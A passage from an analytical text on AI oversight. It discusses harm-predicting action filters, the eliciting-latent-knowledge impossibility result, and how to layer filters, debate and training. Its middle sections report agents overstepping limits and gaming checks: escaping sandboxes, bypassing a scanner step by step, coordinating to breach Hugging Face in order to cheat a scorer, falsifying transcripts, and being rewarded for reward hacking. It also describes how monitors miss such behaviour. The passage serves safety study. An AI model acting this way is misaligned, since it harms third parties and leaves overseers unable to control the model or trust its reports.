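The predictor also needs labels for harm. In the 2024 paper by Bengio and colleagues, harm may appear in the data as an observed result of an action. If it doesn't, something else has to decide whether the result was harmful. They consider it impractical for people to label large numbers of examples by hand. A language model that has learned human preferences could do the labelling instead, but they acknowledge that this may be unreliable. The predictor would then depend on that model's judgment. If the model takes matching names as proof of a duplicate, it will label the loss of the only backup as harmless, and the predictor will learn from that label.

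The harm threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. If a false alarm costs $50 in delays and the loss of the database costs $500,000, blocking is worthwhile whenever the risk is above 50/500,000, or 0.01%. If the loss costs $5 million, the threshold falls to 0.001%. The predictor can forecast repair bills and lost sales, but people decide how much weight, if any, to give the harm to customers.

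Finally, a filter may refer uncertain actions to a person, but these are often the hardest to judge, so human judgment is again the bottleneck where it matters most. A predictor can help by giving reasons for its probability. The AI forecaster in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* gave a 7% chance that the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. Its reasons included the more than 200 viruses that cause colds and the difficulty of getting people to use nasal sprays regularly. A reviewer can check such reasons one at a time, but may also just accept the number, as most testers in Anthropic's study accepted dangerous commands.

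### Harm and recorded harm

Even when harm is easy to define and observe, the predictor learns about it through a record. Suppose a script tries to restore the customer database every night and writes "passed" or "failed" in a log, which becomes part of the predictor's training data. There are two theories of what the log entries mean:

- τ*: the entry shows whether the database is actually lost.
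- τ†: the entry shows only what the recording process reports, whatever happened to the database.

The 2024 paper by Bengio and colleagues shows that correct records can't separate theories like these. While the recording works, both give every entry the same probability, so the ratio between them never changes:

> P(τ* | Z) / P(τ† | Z) = P(τ*) / P(τ†)

If the theories start out equally probable, they remain so after a million correct entries, because they make the same predictions about any correct entry.

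τ* and τ† make different predictions about an agent that deletes the database and changes the script so that it always writes "passed". τ† predicts no harm, because none will appear in the log. If the filter allows these actions, the next "passed" entry makes the predictor worse by shifting it toward τ†, the wrong theory, which predicted that entry. The entry is very unlikely under τ*. If it is 100 times as likely under τ†, a single night changes the odds of τ* to τ† from 1:1 to 1:100.

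Bengio and colleagues' partial remedy uses the cautious filter from the exploding-bandit experiment, which keeps every plausible theory and acts on the highest estimate of harm. If the caution parameter α is low enough, both theories very probably stay in the set while the recording works. If τ* also treats tampering with the record as harmful, it assigns a high probability of harm to the first tampering attempt, and the filter blocks that attempt. The record remains correct, so both theories are still in the set at the next attempt.

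A filter that averages over theories gives less protection. Suppose τ* puts the risk of tampering at 90% and τ† puts it at 0.1%. If the two theories are equally probable, the average is about 45% and the filter blocks the action. If the prior favors τ† by 1,000 to 1, the average is 0.19%, and a filter with a threshold of 0.2% allows the action. The Scientist AI approximates such an average, so its decisions depend heavily on which theory its prior favors.

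The remedy protects a working record but can't fix one that was incomplete from the start. In variant C, if the nightly script tests only the most recent backup, the loss of every older one never appears in the log, even if the agent tampers with nothing. The remedy also requires a very low α, which made the filter reject almost every action in the bandit experiment. If the filter misses even one act of tampering, the false entries may push τ* out of the set.

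### A weather reporter that has to guess about sunshine

The trouble with the log is one case of a broader problem, which Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu named "eliciting latent knowledge" in 2021. An AI system may know things that people can't check, and the problem is how to train it to report what it knows instead of what a person would conclude.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize the problem mathematically in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In their main example, an AI weather reporter receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, and answers questions about the weather. Developers can check its answers about these measurements, but they have no measurement of sunshine. A capable reporter can make a good guess about sunshine because it affects the other measurements. The developers, however, can reward an answer about sunshine only according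 to their own best guess.

Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it gives the value the system considers most probable. A football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time will sometimes make an honest call that is wrong. But Friedl and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, honest and truthful answers are the same for a system that is capable enough and has enough information to determine the answer. Developers who know the truth can therefore reward honesty by rewarding correct answers.

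The difficulty is that an evaluation simulator, which gives the answer the evaluator would consider correct, earns the same reward. Suppose the developers assume that a day is sunny exactly when it is warm and dry, and this assumption happens to be right for all 1,000 days in the training data.

| System | 1,000 training days | A warm, dry day with thick cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Honest reporter | 1,000 correct answers | Infers from the measurements that there was no sunshine |
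| Evaluation simulator | 1,000 correct answers | Answers that it was sunny, as the developers would |

The feedback contains no mistakes, but it can't distinguish the two systems because they differ only on days when the developers would be wrong. An honest reporter would be most useful on those days.

### What the theorem proves

Friedl and colleagues first consider an evaluator whose mistakes during training the system can learn to predict. Every system with the best possible training performance is then an evaluation simulator, because it scores higher by repeating the evaluator's mistakes than by giving its own best guess. Random mistakes need not have this effect. Burns and colleagues found the same contrast when they trained student models on labels with random and systematic errors.

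The main theorem covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training. It has four conditions:

- The reward depends on the evaluator's best guess.
- That guess is right in every training situation.
- It is wrong in at least one situation outside training.
- The training strategy is indifferent between systems that perform optimally in training.

Under these conditions, training may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest system. The proof compares the goal of giving the most probable answer with the goal of matching the evaluator. The same behavior is optimal for both goals in training, so a system with the second goal performs optimally, and an indifferent strategy does not rule it out.

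The theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty from feedback on behavior alone. It gives no probability, so an honest system could still be far more likely than a dishonest one. A method that examines the system's internal activity might provide such a guarantee, and Friedl and colleagues suggest this as future work.

Several of the assumptions are generous to the developers. One is that the evaluator understands correctly how the world works and lacks only some observations. Another is that the system and the developers divide the world into the same variables, and that every question refers clearly to one of them. A very capable system might use concepts that have no human equivalent, and it would then be unclear what an honest answer is. The result about learnable mistakes, unlike the main theorem, also assumes that the system's answer affects the world only through the system's own reward.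 This limits the result, because a filter's answers also affect the world by determining which actions run.

Friedl and colleagues say their results also apply to systems that are not agents, and name the Scientist AI as an example. Lacking goals does not obviously protect a system, because their argument requires only that two ways of answering questions fit the training data equally well. One of the group, Francis Rhys Ward, is also an author of LawZero's safety case.

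Unlike the weather reporter, the Scientist AI gives probabilities. Friedl and colleagues define honesty for systems that give a single answer, so their definition would need some adjustment. The problem would remain, because a proper scoring rule rewards honest probabilities only when someone knows the outcome, and in the weather example nobody knows whether the sun was shining.

### LawZero's reply

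In the safety case, Bengio and colleagues respond that the predictor doesn't learn the meaning of "X is true" from an evaluator's verdicts. The probability of X has to fit many kinds of evidence, including measurements, translations and paraphrases of X, statements that follow from it or contradict it, and claims from many sources.

For the weather reporter, this evidence might include the output of solar panels, photographs with sharp shadows and a diary entry about a day at the beach. If "it was sunny" meant "the developers would call it sunny", that meaning would explain the developers' labels but not the solar panels' output on a warm, dry, cloudy day.

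The reply also depends on the prior giving more weight to theories with shorter descriptions. A theory that gives "it was sunny" a second, hidden meaning needs a longer description, so it has to make better predictions to compensate. Bengio and colleagues therefore expect the plain meaning to end up more probable, but this remains an assumption.

The paper concedes that this only partly solves the problem. But it argues that its safety bound doesn't require a complete solution, because a hidden goal that never showed up in the Explainer's statements would still need many coordinated errors to cause serious harm.

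That answer covers a predictor that departs from the posterior, but not a posterior in which "harm" has the wrong meaning. The bound measures danger by the posterior's estimate of H. If "harm" there means "recorded harm", a predictor that matches the posterior perfectly can count as safe even if its filter lets an agent delete the database and falsify the log. Bengio and colleagues say their theorems do not settle whether the posterior recognizes the relevant hazards. LawZero's reply on this point depends entirely on the varied evidence and the preference for short descriptions.

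### Does the preference for short explanations break the tie?

The impossibility theorem applies only if the training strategy favors neither the honest system nor the simulator. LawZero's prior, however, favors the shorter of two theories that fit the data equally well. If each additional bit of description halves a theory's prior probability, and the honest theory is 10 bits shorter, it starts with an advantage of 2¹⁰, or about 1,000 to 1. Data that both theories fit equally well don't change that ratio.

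LawZero's training loss also penalizes any departure from the posterior, even on questions that nobody can check, so in principle the Scientist AI does not satisfy the theorem's premise.

But this helps only if the honest theory is the shorter one, and there are plausible arguments on both sides. In LawZero's favor, the predictor already needs an accurate model of the weather to predict the solar panels, so using that model to define "it was sunny" adds little to the theory's length. However, most of the training data records what people said, so the predictor also needs an accurate model of how people reach conclusions. Defining "it was sunny" as what a well-informed person would conclude may add just as little. If the simulator is 10 bits shorter, the same prior favors it by about 1,000 to 1.

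The varied evidence rules out crude simulators, such as one that calls every warm, dry day sunny. It is much less effective against a simulator that reports what a careful expert would conclude from all the evidence, because the expert also looks at the solar output. Such a simulator makes only the mistakes experts make, so it would be very useful in everyday work, but its judgment would be no better than the best human overseer's.

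Friedl and colleagues call a strategy indifferent between two systems if, "for all the developers know", it may produce either one. By that definition, LawZero's strategy is still indifferent, because nobody has shown which theory is shorter and its developers can't rule out that training will produce the simulator. A real neural network also would not select theories strictly by their length in bits, and which theory it learned would depend on its architecture and training.

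The theorem and LawZero's claim are compatible, because the theorem rules out certainty and LawZero claims only a high probability. To get some evidence about that probability, developers could collect questions on which experts agreed but later measurements proved them wrong, remove those measurements from the training data, and check whether the predictor gives the experts' answer or the correct one. Giving the experts' answer would not prove that the predictor is a simulator, because the remaining evidence may have supported that answer. But if it often gave the correct answer, that would be good evidence that it does more than imitate expert opinion.

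### Four kinds of question

How far a predictor escapes human judgment depends on the question.

| Kind of question | Example | What can correct the predictor | What still depends on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observable soon | Will this command take the database offline within an hour? | The outcome | The definition of harm, the threshold and a reliable record |
| Observable late | Will the company need its 2019 backups in a lawsuit before 2035? | The outcome, years later, and similar past cases until then | The choice of similar cases |
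| Never observable | Did the agent intend to hide the deletion? | Other evidence that bears on the answer | Assumptions about what words mean where nobody can check |
| Matter of value | How much risk to old backups is worth saving $10,000 a year? | No outcome can | The answer itself |

The case for a predictor is strongest on questions whose outcomes are known soon. An outcome can show that a forecast was wrong even if every expert agreed with it, and the forecasting results suggest that models can learn to compete with the best human forecasters. The company still has to define harm and set a threshold, but it can do that once for thousands of actions, with time to consult others, whereas a judge in a training scheme may have to assess every difficult answer.

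When outcomes arrive late, developers can test predictors on past events. Hindustan Times describes how forecasting companies give their systems only the data that was available before some past event, then see how changes to the system would have affected the forecast. This works if the future resembles the past. Bengio and colleagues assume that it does, at least in that the same causal laws apply. The assumption is reasonable for disk failures, but a company may have no similar past cases for a new kind of harm that only highly capable agents could cause.

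Better instruments can turn a latent fact into an observed one, as Friedl and colleagues show with the example of Neptune. Astronomers inferred that the planet existed from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and in September 1846 Johann Galle found it with a telescope about one degree from its calculated position. An observable fact can also become latent. The AI forecast that gave respiratory infections a 7% chance of halving included the caveat that the United States doesn't routinely count colds across the population. Even if the rate does halve by 2040, it may be hard to demonstrate.

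Some facts will probably stay hidden. Bengio and colleagues give intentions, thoughts and beliefs as examples of things people can only infer. For such questions, they judge accuracy against the posterior, which is the probability that the data and the prior support. A predictor that assigns a 30% probability to an agent hiding something is accurate if the posterior is 30%. With enough computing power, it could calculate this correctly, but no later observation would show whether that particular agent was hiding something. An action filter may depend on such an estimate to catch an agent that behaves well only while someone is assessing it.

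A predictor can forecast what people will say about questions of value, but someone still has to decide whose opinion counts, as in debate. Bengio and colleagues say that even if moral claims are objectively true or false, nothing guarantees that the predictor will converge on the moral truth.

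## OpenAI's long-running agents in 2026: training and monitoring under strain

In 2026, some of OpenAI's agents got past the limits meant to contain them while trying to finish their tasks. The company has since described how it trained and monitored these agents, so the cases show both kinds of oversight in use at one company. OpenAI has not reported testing a predictive oversight layer, debate or amplification in any of these cases, so we can only infer what those methods would have changed.

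### A model that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they hit a restriction, but this one often looked for a way around it. In one test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, but the benchmark's instructions were to post them on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then used it to post the results on GitHub.

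In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to its problem. When a scanner blocked its first attempt, the model got past it with a series of steps that each looked acceptable. It wrote, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was trying to get around the scanner.

A filter that checks one action at a time can miss this because the evidence lies in how the steps relate. After a refusal, an agent may rebuild the same request in pieces, each of which looks like ordinary work. The deleted backups in variant C of the server example pose the same difficulty.

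OpenAI paused internal use of the model and changed its training and monitoring. It had found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long sessions, so it trained this one to retain them. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions for signs that the agent is bypassing a safety boundary or a user's instruction. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

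To test the new safeguards, OpenAI recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, though the model didn't always repeat its earlier behavior. The safeguards caught "considerably more misaligned actions", and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It gave no catch rate, false-alarm rate or number of cases, so readers can't compare this monitor with auto mode.

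The severity ratings depended partly on luck. In one missed case, the agent tried to stop every process it had permission to stop on its machine, but the command timed out and did nothing. OpenAI restored limited access after the test, and by July 20 it had seen no serious circumvention in several weeks.

### The attack on Hugging Face

On the day it published that post, OpenAI found evidence that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents had been taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 26, most of the activity came from an internal research model trained for persistence, and GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved.

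The agents were supposed to have no contact with the internet or with one another. They gained both kinds of contact through a shared internal service, and from July 11 to 13 they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. One agent coordinated much of the earlier work and handed out about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results would help the group.

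The agents were mostly trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI's 898 ExploitGym tasks include 198 that no model has ever solved, some of which may be impossible. These 198 make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the answers without solving the tasks. But they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained an answer, so they looked for ways to make a false solution appear legitimate. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented the check the agents were trying to defeat.

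METR's review was independent but limited. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, worked at OpenAI for six days. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 in free API credits. To read about 1,300 very long transcripts, they relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text.

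### What training had rewarded

METR did not investigate the earlier training incidents, so the explanation for the behavior comes from OpenAI's own review. OpenAI searched millions of records from training and evaluation runs and found that it had sometimes rewarded agents for breaking out of a task's limits.

In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without access to the original. It found a way to access the original, copied it and received a reward. In another, an agent had to make a post on a test site show a particular time, but the site offered no way to set the time. The agent gave itself extra privileges on the system, changed the time and received a reward. In both cases, J in the training formula scored the result without accounting for how the agent had produced it.

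Faulty tasks added to the problem. On May 8, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent in training an impossible task, which required files the agent couldn't reach because OpenAI had blocked its internet access. The agent tried to break through the shared service and failed, but within days other agents were using the service to ask one another for missing files.

OpenAI also found that agents probed systems outside their task more often as training progressed in runs that contributed to the main model. The overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed about the same, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data with other agents, became much more common. OpenAI thinks agents generalized this from training with an approved collaboration tool.

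These trends suggest that training reinforced the behavior, but they don't show how much of it training caused. OpenAI reports no comparison with a model trained without the faulty rewards, and a more capable agent may simply find more openings. The remedy isn't entirely obvious either, because OpenAI sometimes wants agents to find shortcuts.

Debate might have caught the copied library, although this is an inference. A critic that could read the agent's actions might have pointed to the copied file, and a judge could easily have checked the claim. But the copied library worked, so debate would have helped only if it had also covered how the agent obtained the code.

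### What OpenAI checked before actions ran

OpenAI switched off several safeguards for the evaluations to measure the models' full abilities. The agents ran without its usual standing instructions, auto-review, or its classifiers for dangerous cyber activity. Auto-review is an action filter in which a second model checks actions that need extra permissions, similar to Claude Code's auto mode. The agents still had a sandbox and network restrictions, which limit what an action can reach but don't judge whether it is harmful.

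After the attack, OpenAI tested some of the missing safeguards. In preliminary experiments, the standing instructions and surrounding software from its coding product could reduce attacks on systems outside the task to less than 1% of the original rate. Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each recorded run OpenAI tested.

The only quantified reduction therefore came from changing the agents' instructions and software setup, not from filtering their actions. OpenAI gives neither an exact catch rate nor a false-alarm rate for auto-review. Flagging an action in a recording is also easier than stopping a live agent, which could try something else when blocked, as the long-running model did with the scanner.

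Judging from how such filters work, a predictive oversight layer would plausibly have assigned a high probability of harm to entering another company's systems with someone else's credentials. It would probably have assigned a much lower one to leaving a note in a shared service, which is where the cooperation began. Because ExploitGym tasks require agents to carry out attacks, the predictor would also have faced the unusual difficulty of separating attacks on the assigned target from attacks on anything else.

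### What OpenAI noticed only afterwards

OpenAI had warnings before July 11. Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and found cases of disallowed internet access. Later alerts led to investigations, but OpenAI did not connect them with an attack on another company until July 20.

| Date | What OpenAI detected | How it responded |
|---|---|---|
| June 27 | Suspicious network activity, traced to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
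| July 5 | A takeover of the shared service, after heavy agent traffic had made it crash | Rebuilt the service and resumed cyber evaluations on July 7 |
| July 19 | Unusual activity linked to another ExploitGym run | Stopped the evaluations and linked the agents to Hugging Face the next day |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI accepts that some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response, and says its incident leaders had not understood how significant the message board was. Automated tools produced alerts in June, but people had to interpret them, and they let the run continue.

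OpenAI estimates that its current monitor of the models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This estimate is encouraging, but OpenAI revised the monitor after the attack, when it knew what to look for. And an earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it.

OpenAI learned about the faulty rewards even later, when it reviewed old training records, and by then the training had shaped the model.

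### Harm spread over many agents

A monitor that reviews one agent's whole sequence of actions can still miss harm that several agents cause together. Suppose three agents each carry out one step of variant C. One stops copying backups to the second site, another deletes older backups from the first, and a third releases the idle disks. Each agent's history contains only one of these steps, which is reasonable on its own.

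In the filter formula, h is the history of the agent that proposes the action. With n agents that can affect one another, the filter needs all of their histories:

> run a only if P(H = 1 | h₁, h₂, …, hₙ, a) ≤ C

In the July attack, one agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed publicly and posted them on the board, where agents in other runs could use them. A monitor that followed only one run could miss where the credentials came from or any later use of them.

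Numbers also favor the agents. Suppose a filter misses a certain harmful action 1% of the time, independently for each attempt. A single agent that tries once has a 1% chance of success, but the chance that at least one of 700 agents succeeds is

> 1 − 0.99⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 0.999

If the agents share what they learn, one agent getting past the filter can be enough for all of them. Misses are rarely independent in practice, so the true chance of at least one miss could be much lower than a calculation that assumes independence would give. Even so, a miss rate measured on single agents is a poor guide to the risk from a group.

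Reading the pooled records would take one person more than 190 hours, at 10 seconds for each of the 70,000 messages and files. Amplification could divide that work, but it might not have helped. If each copy of a model reviewed one agent, the split would hide the connections between agents, and someone would still have to ask whether the agents were cooperating. This too is inference. However, a large group is harder to hide than a single agent, and the volume of agent activity crashed the shared service in July.

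The records also have to be reliable. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says it observed attempts to falsify the record of agents' actions, but none changed the logs its monitors use. The two may be describing different records, but a monitor that reads a falsified transcript would have the same weakness as a predictor trained on a false log.

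### Faster monitoring in August

In August, OpenAI extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes two stages of monitoring. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the actions, the available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computation needed to run the models.

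OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. For likely violations of critical security boundaries, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false, and otherwise they are expected to pause the activity. An agent may therefore continue for up to an hour after the concern is detected. In July, the agents took just under 13 hours to go from running code on one Hugging Face machine to administrative control across several groups of machines. A pause within an hour would have prevented much of that damage, but it would come too late to stop an agent from deleting a database with a single command.

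### Alignment training, containment and monitoring together

On September 20, a research model in training used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for 11 days. During the pause, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI does not claim to have met that standard, which it calls an "aspirational north star".

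The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarizes the three parts of the guidelines. For alignment training, developers should clean their training tasks and penalize agents that exploit the environment. For containment, they should use models from their own training runs to attack the sandbox and the services around it. For monitoring, they should aim to catch nearly all misaligned actions, pause a run automatically before it causes harm, and keep transcripts that nobody can alter. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the later use of a model.

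One recommendation is to keep a model's step-by-step reasoning hidden from the automated graders used in training, because a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks could learn to hide a plan to cheat from the monitor. OpenAI has good reason to protect this evidence, since the July agents' reasoning was very explicit about trying to deceive the scorer.

The guidelines also change who can stop a run. Several senior managers should review the safety case, and each should have a veto, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. A run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time. This pause would not address what happened in June, when staff answered the alert and let the run continue. The reviewers would also all work for the company whose training they could delay.

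OpenAI resumed training on October 1 without live internet access. Before resuming, it had teams of agents attack its defenses, and the agents escaped sandboxes, reached the internet and communicated across barriers meant to separate them. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI said it found no trivial way for agents to get online without its monitors noticing, which does not rule out harder ways.

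In a pilot review published on October 22, METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, including one that agents could have used to let hundreds of actions escape it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

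According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026), the company relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it is least sure of a model's behavior, and more on alignment and system-level controls once the model has wider access. It now monitors all internal use that involves tools. It can also stop a research run's output within 35 seconds of an order to do so, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, though that figure doesn't include the time people need to decide to give the order.

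By December 1, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, had proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. As InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports, developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model crossed a limit. The criteria for the first limit would focus on whether developers can monitor the model, because OpenAI has found that models become harder to monitor as they become more capable. The proposal does not specify how to enforce the limits.

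OpenAI would set them partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. This is a serious gap for long-running agents because, in the July evaluations, an agent could become more likely to join the message board when OpenAI allowed it more reasoning.

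## What each approach catches and whether they combine

At OpenAI, training had rewarded agents for breaking out of their tasks, and the staff who received the first warnings let the agents continue. Two approaches protect better than one only if the second catches failures the first misses, which depends on what each can catch and how often both miss the same failure.

### Six failures and four approaches

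The entries in this table are judgments based on the cases and experiments described so far, none of which compared all four approaches on the same failures.

| Failure | Action filter | Debate | Amplification | Weak-to-strong supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | Often catches it, if the filter has facts that the agent lacks | Often, if the opponent finds the mistake during training | Sometimes, if a subquestion covers the missing fact | Sometimes, if the student already knows better than its labels |
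| Reward hacking | Only if the trick causes something that counts as harm | Often, because the opponent earns a reward for exposing the trick | Only if someone asks how the agent got its result | Rarely, if the labels consistently reward the trick |
| Harm spread over many steps | Only if the filter has the full history of every agent involved | Only if the debate covers the whole plan | Rarely, if the split separates the steps | Rarely, if each label covers a single step |
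| Good behavior only while assessed | Often, because the filter checks actions in real use | Rarely, because the agent later works without an opponent | Rarely, because the agent later works without the tree of subquestions | Rarely, because the labels cover only training |
| Misuse or injected instructions | Often, if the filter judges the harm as well as the user's permission | Only if training included similar attacks | Only if training included similar attacks | Only if training included similar attacks |
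| Error by the overseer itself | No, but developers can correct the filter without retraining the agent | Partly, because an opponent can correct the judge's facts but not a firm bias | Partly, if repeated answers to a subquestion disagree | Often for random errors, rarely for systematic ones |

The approaches differ most on an agent that behaves well only while someone assesses it. A training scheme rewards the good behavior it observes, but the agent is then deployed without the debate or the labels. A filter checks actions on the live system, where the agent misbehaves. If the agent tries to delete a folder, the filter has to predict that the deletion would do harm, but it doesn't have to detect that the agent is deceptive.

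Debate is better than a filter at catching reward hacking. When the storage agent removes billing labels to lower the reported cost, no data is lost, so a filter would probably allow it unless its definition of harm includes false reports. In a debate, the opponent could win by pointing out that the invoice hasn't changed.

### Stopping one action and shaping all of them

A filter can block an agent from deleting the only backups, but it doesn't change the agent, which may propose the same deletion again. The filter also can't supply the right action. In *OSGuard*, the agent gets a limited number of attempts to revise a blocked action before the task fails. Training could teach the agent to compare the two folders before proposing anything.

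Letting the agent try again also reduces safety somewhat. If a filter misses 17% of harmful proposals and the agent submits three versions of the same bad action, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.83³, or 43%, assuming independent misses.

Training affects everything an agent does, including the advice it gives and the actions that no filter checks. *AI SAFETY* (Lu and Bengio, 2026) describes security tests in which a configuration error connected Claude models to the real internet. An older model kept attacking after it recognized that its target was probably real, while a newer model stopped when it reached the same conclusion. These incidents show that a model's own behavior matters when the controls around it fail, although two incidents can't show that better training made the difference.

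Once training is over, though, the training scheme can't stop a particular action. Lu and Bengio also cite an ABC News report about an Australian who asked his agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waitlist for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system let it cancel other people's places, and it removed the person at the front of the queue. The user immediately asked it to undo the change, but it couldn't restore the reservation. A filter could have blocked the cancellation, and so could an ordinary permission check in the booking system.

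They sort the failures in this and other incidents from 2026 into ten kinds. Two lie mainly in the model, five in the system around it and three in both. The system failures include weak passwords and missing permission checks, which no training signal for the agent can fix.

### Training first, filtering afterwards

The most obvious combination is to train the agent well and then filter its actions. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind plan for this. For their model-level defenses, they propose using debate or a similar scheme to produce a training signal, then training the model on a wide range of inputs, including some chosen to make it fail. They prefer debate to weak-to-strong supervision because they are more hopeful about improving the signal than about controlling how a model generalizes from a flawed one.

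System-level defenses treat the model like an employee who may be working against the company. Developers limit what it can access, and they log and monitor its actions. If a monitor flags an action, the system can shut the agent down, send the case for a detailed audit or replace the action with a safer one. It can also ask the agent for several alternatives and run the least suspicious one. If they all look suspicious, that is another reason for an audit.

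Shah and colleagues want the second line of defense mainly because of rare failures. Good oversight in training may ensure that a model behaves well on average but miss a situation that almost never occurs in training. In an extreme case, a deceptive model might misbehave only when it receives the prime factors of a particular large number. The model could check the factors quickly, but testers who don't know them can't create that input during training.

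A filter doesn't need information about the trigger, because it checks the action that follows. But it still has to detect harm in a situation that may be unlike anything in its training data.

### When two layers miss the same actions

Suppose there are 1,000 situations in which an agent would cause harm without safety training. Training fixes its behavior in 900 of them, so the flaw remains with probability 0.10. In a test on harmful actions from all 1,000 situations, the filter misses 170, or 0.17. How often both layers fail depends on which actions the filter misses:

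> independent failures: 0.10 × 0.17 = 0.017
>
> filter misses 60% of what training left: 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.06

Of the 1,000 situations, 17 end in harm in the first case and 60 in the second. The filter's test result is 170 misses in both cases, because in the second it misses 60 of the 100 remaining actions and 110 of the other 900. The important miss rate is the one for harmful actions that the trained agent still proposes. Anthropic's published miss rate of 17% for overeager actions is useful because trained models really took those actions. Its miss rate on synthetic data leaks is less informative about the harmful actions that remain after training.

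The two layers will tend to fail together if both lack the same fact. If nothing in the records shows that a folder is the only backup, the judge in training and the filter may both mistake it for a duplicate. The layers may also fail together if developers use similar models for both. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which discusses software that AI systems write and check, cites a study of twelve models on 224 programming problems. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have with independent failures.

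Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured the overlap between action filters on 1,119 labeled agent actions, 560 of which should have been blocked. The test compared language models with a fixed set of 174 rules that search an action's text for dangerous patterns.

| Pair of filters | Each misses alone | Both would miss if independent | Both missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two language models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
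| Rules and a language model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Two language models together missed almost five times as many actions as independence would predict, while the rules and a language model came close to the prediction. Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers:

> n = ln(share that all layers miss) / ln(g)

Here g is the geometric mean of the layers' separate miss rates. The two language models in the table are equivalent to about 1.3 independent layers, and the rules combined with a language model to about 2. In the example with training and a filter, a joint failure rate of 0.06 gives n ≈ 1.4. Pairing language models from different companies brought no clear advantage.

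A layer's accuracy when tested alone was also a poor guide to how much it added to a stack. Adding rules for cloud services reduced the rule set's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting referrals to a person as misses. But the new rules caught nothing that any combination of three language models had missed.

Neither the results nor Yang's formal tests establish that rules and language models fail independently. The developers had tuned the rules on some of the test material, and on a separate set of cloud and infrastructure actions, the rules missed 52.9% of those that should have been blocked. Nobody in the tests was trying to evade the filters, and an attacker who knows the rules can write a command that matches none of them.

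Extra layers also add false alarms, because any layer can block an action. Two filters that each wrongly block 0.4% of harmless actions will together block up to 0.8%. If the filters refer doubtful actions to a person, the results depend on how well that person decides. One of the language models missed 1.4% of dangerous actions if a referral counts as a catch and 9.8% if it doesn't.

Yang did not study the overlap between a filter and a training scheme, but the results suggest using different kinds of evidence for the two. A predictor that learns from recorded outcomes might not miss the same actions that human judges overlooked during training, though developers would have to measure this.

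### Conditions that defeat several approaches

Dung and Mai examine the overlap among training methods. They begin with ten layers that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten layers fail together one time in ten billion. If the failures always coincide, all ten fail together one time in ten, so nine of the layers add nothing.

The paper then considers seven alignment techniques and seven conditions that might defeat them. It argues from the literature, without experiments, which techniques each condition would defeat. The table gives its verdicts on four of the techniques. The other three are training on human feedback, training on AI feedback, and representation engineering, which changes a model's internal activity directly.

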